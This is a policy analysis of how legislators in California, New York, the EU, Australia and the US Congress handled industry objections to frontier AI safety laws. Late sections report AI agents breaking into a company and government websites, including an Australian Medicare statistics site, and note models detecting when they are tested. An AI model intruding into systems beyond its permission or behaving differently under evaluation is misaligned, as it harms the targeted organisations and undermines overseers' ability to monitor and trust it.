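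Approval systems need the most protection against capture because they could allow both kinds. An official who can delay one company's model can help its competitors, and a company that advises on the tests can make them easier for itself. In his June essay, Amodei asked for safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and for the power to block models to be limited to four kinds of risk. Published criteria and the same deadlines for everyone would make favoritism easier to detect, especially if officials had to explain each refusal in writing.

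Limiting the regulator to those risks would also help protect it from lobbying by groups outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could all try to use a central AI regulator to protect their own work from automation. They would have little reason to lobby an agency that could act only on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research.

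## How lawmakers have acted on the industry's objections

California has the fullest record of how lawmakers treat the industry's objections. In 2024, companies sent legislators detailed letters about SB 1047, and legislators amended the bill in response. The governor vetoed it anyway, and the state passed a much lighter law a year later. New York followed California's lead, and the EU and Australia also made concessions. In the second half of 2026, American lawmakers began to move away from such concessions.

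### The fight over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have required outside audits and made companies that rented out large computing clusters check whether customers planned to train a covered model.

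None of the largest technology companies supported California's AI bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites a mid-2024 legislative analysis that listed Google as opposed unless amended, IBM as fully opposed and Meta as having "concerns". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Google told lawmakers California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta argued that developers would stop publishing open models if they were held responsible for everything other people did with them.

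Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and Chinese developers still took the lead in open-weight models. The bill therefore cannot explain their lead, though this doesn't prove it would have been harmless.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most detailed objections. The firm argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect start-ups because many had already raised more than that to train models, though a start-up can raise $100 million without spending it all on one model. Its argument about modified models was better, because the bill then set no minimum cost for them and could have covered a start-up that adapted somebody else's model. The firm also compared the compute threshold to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers"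 less powerful than a modern phone.

The industry also objected to a certificate describing the harms a model might cause, which developers would have had to sign under penalty of perjury. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates useless to readers. The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener called that claim "categorically false". Perjury requires a willful falsehood, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime.

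OpenAI (2024) objected mainly to the state's role. It wrote that weapons risks were a matter for federal agencies with policy and technical expertise, that states would compete with those agencies for scarce experts, and that engineers might leave California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was largely right, so he had little to offer OpenAI, because changing a deadline or a fine would not have addressed its objection to state regulation.

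### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic instead sent the legislature a list of changes that would win its support. In its July letter, Anthropic (2024) accepted that developers should publish safety plans, but argued that nobody yet knew enough to dictate their contents. It said its own plan had taken months to write, and the first product launch under it had still exposed many ambiguities. It argued that a state agency with no experience of building models could easily require the wrong precautions.

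Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Before any harm occurred, the state would punish developers only if they failed to publish or follow a plan, lied about it or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The company called this shared liability the core of its proposal.

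Wiener announced amendments on August 15 and said they took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the main ones:

- Civil penalties replaced criminal penalties for false statements.
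- The bill no longer created a Frontier Model Division, although an existing state agency took over some of its functions.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.
- Modified models got a new threshold, which addressed the complaint about start-ups.

The third change, from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", probably mattered most. To give reasonable assurance, a developer must show that a model will not cause a catastrophe, which current tests cannot do. Under the reasonable care standard, the developer must behave sensibly, which courts have long judged in negligence cases.

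On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the bill was now halfway between the original version and Anthropic's own proposal. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain, and that companies like itself could feasibly comply. Wiener had refused several requests, so the bill still required computing companies to check their customers and let the attorney general ask a court to intervene before any harm had occurred. It also gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident, while Anthropic wanted 15 days.

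The concessions did not win over many opponents. Russell Wald of Stanford's AI institute told the Los Angeles Times that they were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities or open-source developers. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged a veto. The Senate had approved the bill 32 to 1 in May, but the final vote was 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

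### The governor's reasons

Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, but he rejected two of the industry's arguments in his veto message (Newsom, 2024). He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and he answered OpenAI directly by writing that a California-only law "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

He mainly objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored how people used a model and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He wanted any law to rest on evidence about where AI was heading.

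The first two reasons are hard to reconcile with Newsom's signing of SB 53 a year later. That law also relies on training compute, is no more tailored to how people use a model, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If size had been the decisive problem, he would have had more reason to object to SB 53. He more likely signed it because it required much less of developers and because an expert group had supplied the evidence he had asked for.

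### How SB 1047 became SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders to convene a working group. One of them, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had opposed SB 1047. In the group's final report of June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill, but they rejected the idea that lawmakers should wait for a disaster. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would cause extensive harm, and that lawmakers can also learn from simulations and other industries. Tobacco companies, for example, had for decades hidden what they knew about their products.

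Bommasani and colleagues also found that the evidence had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one comparison, and developers warned in their own reports that their models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Some models had begun to detect when people were testing them. Bommasani and colleagues recommended policies that would produce more evidence, including published safety practices, outside evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and reports of harmful incidents.

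Wiener based SB 53 on those recommendations, but legislators weakened several of them before the final vote. Bennett's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a floor analysis from September, lists the late amendments. The table compares the main provisions across the bills.

| Provision | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53 after the July 2025 amendments | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year | Every year from 2030 | None |
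| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | Developer must disclose whether it can | Not among the subjects a framework must cover |
| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | The same |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | $100 million | $500 million |
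| Catastrophe | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or $1 billion |

SB 53's audit requirement shows how an objection about feasibility can lead to a complete exemption. In July, the bill postponed audits until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to Bennett (2025) in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*. That was a sensible response to a shortage of auditors. In September, legislators removed the audits altogether, although Bommasani and colleagues considered outside evaluation one of the key ways to check companies' claims. Illinois later set audits to start in 2028, which showed that a shorter delay was politically possible.

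The fines fell by more than the table suggests. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

Legislators made other concessions. Developers may send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. A false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Legislators also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. They tightened the law in one respect, by halving the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe.

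Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and the trade group TechNet still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. Legislators made none of the three changes the groups requested in a letter quoted in *Senate Third Reading*: 60 days to correct a violation before any fine, a more flexible reporting deadline, and a clear statement that developers are not responsible for models that other companies have substantially modified.

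The three groups also objected that SB 53 ignored dangerous models from small developers. The working group had likewise cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, but legislators raised the revenue threshold. They had to choose between sparing start-ups and covering every dangerous model, though industry groups had asked for both.

SB 53 resembles Anthropic's July 2024 letter more than it resembles SB 1047. It has the 15-day deadline, lets companies choose the content of their plans, creates no new regulator and leaves contractors out of the whistleblower rules. But it lacks the liability provision that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Anthropic warned in August 2024 that if the law required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval. Anthropic still endorsed SB 53, which adds fines for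 companies that break their own promises but gives them no incentive to make stronger ones.

### New York's law before and after signing

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Gov. Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced most of its text with California's.

| Provision | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as signed |
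|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Not covered |
| Report on each new model | Not required | Required |
| Incident report | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Required every two years |

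The amendments to New York's law met the industry's request for matching state laws, but most of them also weakened the law. New York could have adopted California's definitions and forms without dropping its own audits, and a company would still have needed only one safety framework.

Some changes made the law stricter. New York adopted California's transparency report requirement and created an office with the power to write rules. Gluck also notes that the signed version no longer requires a harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a test that could have excluded many accidents. New York also kept the 72-hour deadline, although Anthropic had said in 2024 that such a short deadline was more likely to distract people dealing with an incident than to help them. The state gave way on the most expensive duties, but not on everything the companies wanted.

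### Europe's code and its simplification package

The EU's legislators had already passed the AI Act when companies began negotiating its code of practice, so the companies could influence only how they would comply. Independent experts published three drafts of the code between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version appeared in July 2025, about two months late.

The code's safety and security part became shorter and left more to developers. It went from 16 commitments in the third draft to ten in the final version, partly because the drafters merged some. The first draft's main list of systemic risks included large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, every developer had to assess four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The final code keeps those four and tells developers to look for others, including risks to fundamental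 rights.

The drafters kept outside evaluation but added exceptions. A developer can skip it if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception addresses the complaint about scarce experts much better than California's decision to drop audits, because the duty takes effect as soon as evaluators become available. But a developer that doesn't want an evaluator may not look very hard for one.

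The simplification package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 mostly concerned companies other than frontier AI developers. The Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months because the necessary technical standards were not ready, and reducing paperwork for medium-sized businesses. These changes addressed complaints from manufacturers and software companies about duplicate rules.

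Frontier developers got no comparable delay. Their duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later, as planned. The package would have increased the control that the Commission's AI Office has over them, by putting it in charge of many products they build on their own models. A frontier developer that also sells high-risk software could benefit from the postponement, but only for that software. An industry group that says the EU has admitted its AI rules were too burdensome is right about high-risk products but mostly wrong about frontier models.

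### Australia's abandoned guardrails

Australia went furthest in accepting the industry's case. In September 2024, its industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight, record-keeping and checks on compliance. The most capable general-purpose models would have counted as high-risk however people used them. The department asked the public whether to put the guardrails into existing laws, a new framework law or a single AI act.

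Business groups generally preferred to rely on existing law, much as a16z did in the US. In August 2025, Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had shown where existing law fell short. The government's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, left them out and relied on existing laws, voluntary guidance and a new AI safety institute.

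Six months later, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the government was preparing tougher AI rules in response. The breach weakens the case for relying on existing law, because a ban on hacking did not stop the agent or make OpenAI notice the intrusion.

The 2024 guardrails probably would not have prevented the breach, because they were meant for companies that supply or use AI in Australia, and OpenAI was running an internal agent overseas. A rule aimed at this kind of incident would have to cover internal use by foreign companies, which Australia would find hard to enforce alone. A duty to notify the victim promptly would be easier to enforce against a company with Australian customers.

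### Why American proposals became stricter in late 2026

In June 2026, members of Congress were still offering developers a three-year halt to state laws on AI development in return for federal duties modeled on those laws. By December, the three main proposals left stronger state laws in place, and two of the proposals would require officials to approve a model before its release.

The summer's incidents explain much of the change. In 2024, critics of SB 1047 could dismiss the risks it addressed as far-off, and even Anthropic described catastrophes as "still hypothetical". After July 2026, lawmakers could point to AI agents that had broken into a company and a government website. Rep. Sara Jacobs cited such break-ins when she announced the SAFE AI Act. The act's provisions on internal use and developers' liability closely match what went wrong.

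But the move toward stricter rules had started earlier. The FRONTIER Act included an emergency power to suspend models when its sponsors introduced it on July 23. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only days before, so the sponsors could hardly have drafted that power in response. A more likely reason is the government's sudden restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June, which showed that officials would stop a release even without a law written for that purpose. After that, a company might reasonably prefer a statute with deadlines and hearings to no statute.

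The industry was also no longer united in its objections. Anthropic had told Newsom in August 2024 that detailed rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", and 22 months later it proposed a power to block models. OpenAI had opposed any state law on frontier safety in 2024, but by 2026 it wanted SB 53 strengthened. Legislators who support binding rules can now cite one frontier developer to answer another's objections.

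The new bills still reflect older objections. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. The $1 billion spending test in California's new SB 27 addresses the complaint about start-ups more convincingly than SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold did. SB 27's lower compute threshold partly addresses Newsom's worry about smaller models, but only for models built by developers that meet the spending test.

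### What each objection achieved

| Place and date | Objection | Concession | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | Perjury charges and a new regulator would deter developers | Wiener removed both from SB 1047 | Audits, shutdown and a ban on unreasonably risky releases, until the veto |
| California, 2024 | States should leave frontier safety to Congress | None; Newsom rejected the argument | The state's freedom to try again |
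| California, 2025 | Audits were premature and fines too high | No audits; maximum fine cut from $10 million to $1 million | Published frameworks and incident reports |
| California, 2025 | A size test misses dangerous models from small developers | None; the revenue threshold rose | Lighter duties for smaller frontier developers |
| New York, 2025 | Different state laws multiply the work | Most of the text now matches California's | 72-hour reports, registration and state rulemaking |
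| EU, 2025 | The draft code was too detailed | Fewer commitments and exceptions to outside evaluation | Binding duties under the AI Act |
| EU, 2025–2026 | Companies could not meet the deadlines | Proposed delay for high-risk systems | Frontier duties on the original schedule |
| Australia, 2025 | Existing law was enough | No mandatory guardrails | Existing law, now under reconsideration |
| US Congress, 2026 | Government restrictions were unpredictable | July's FRONTIER Act set time limits and hearings | A power to suspend dangerous models |

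Objections to a specific provision were the most successful, because lawmakers could remove the perjury clause or lengthen a deadline without giving up the bill. Broad warnings that a law would drive companies away seldom gave lawmakers a particular amendment to make, though they may have contributed to the veto. Wiener told founders at Y Combinator that technology companies had also predicted an exodus over California's 2018 privacy law, and that it "did not happen", The Markup reports.

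### Whether governments estimated costs and benefits

None of these governments seems to have published an estimate comparing what a frontier rule would cost developers with the harm it would prevent. They relied on judgment instead. Newsom's veto message contains no cost figures, and Anthropic gave none when it told him that SB 1047's benefits probably exceeded its costs.

California estimated what SB 53 would cost the state. According to *Senate Third Reading*, the Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year to handle reports, and the Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands of dollars to review the law's definitions. Planning a public computing cluster, which the bill also proposed, would cost about $2.5 million. The analysis gives no figure for developers' costs or for accidents avoided.

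The European Commission's 2021 study estimated compliance costs before legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models. Australia's Productivity Commission estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. That is a reason to worry about delaying AI, but the estimate doesn't measure how much of the gain the guardrails would have put at risk.

Even a rough calculation could have improved some of these decisions. Suppose the audits that California dropped had cost five developers $2 million each per year, $10 million in total, and had cut the risk of a $100 billion disaster by 1%. The audits would have paid for themselves if the yearly chance of such a disaster was at least 1%. Legislators might still have disagreed, but they could have focused on whether the chance was that high.

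The California Assembly analysis quotes the working group's description of incident reporting as "a critical first step toward data-driven assessments" of what regulation costs and achieves. Two months later, legislators narrowed the range of incidents that developers must report, which left the state with less evidence for its next decision about regulation.
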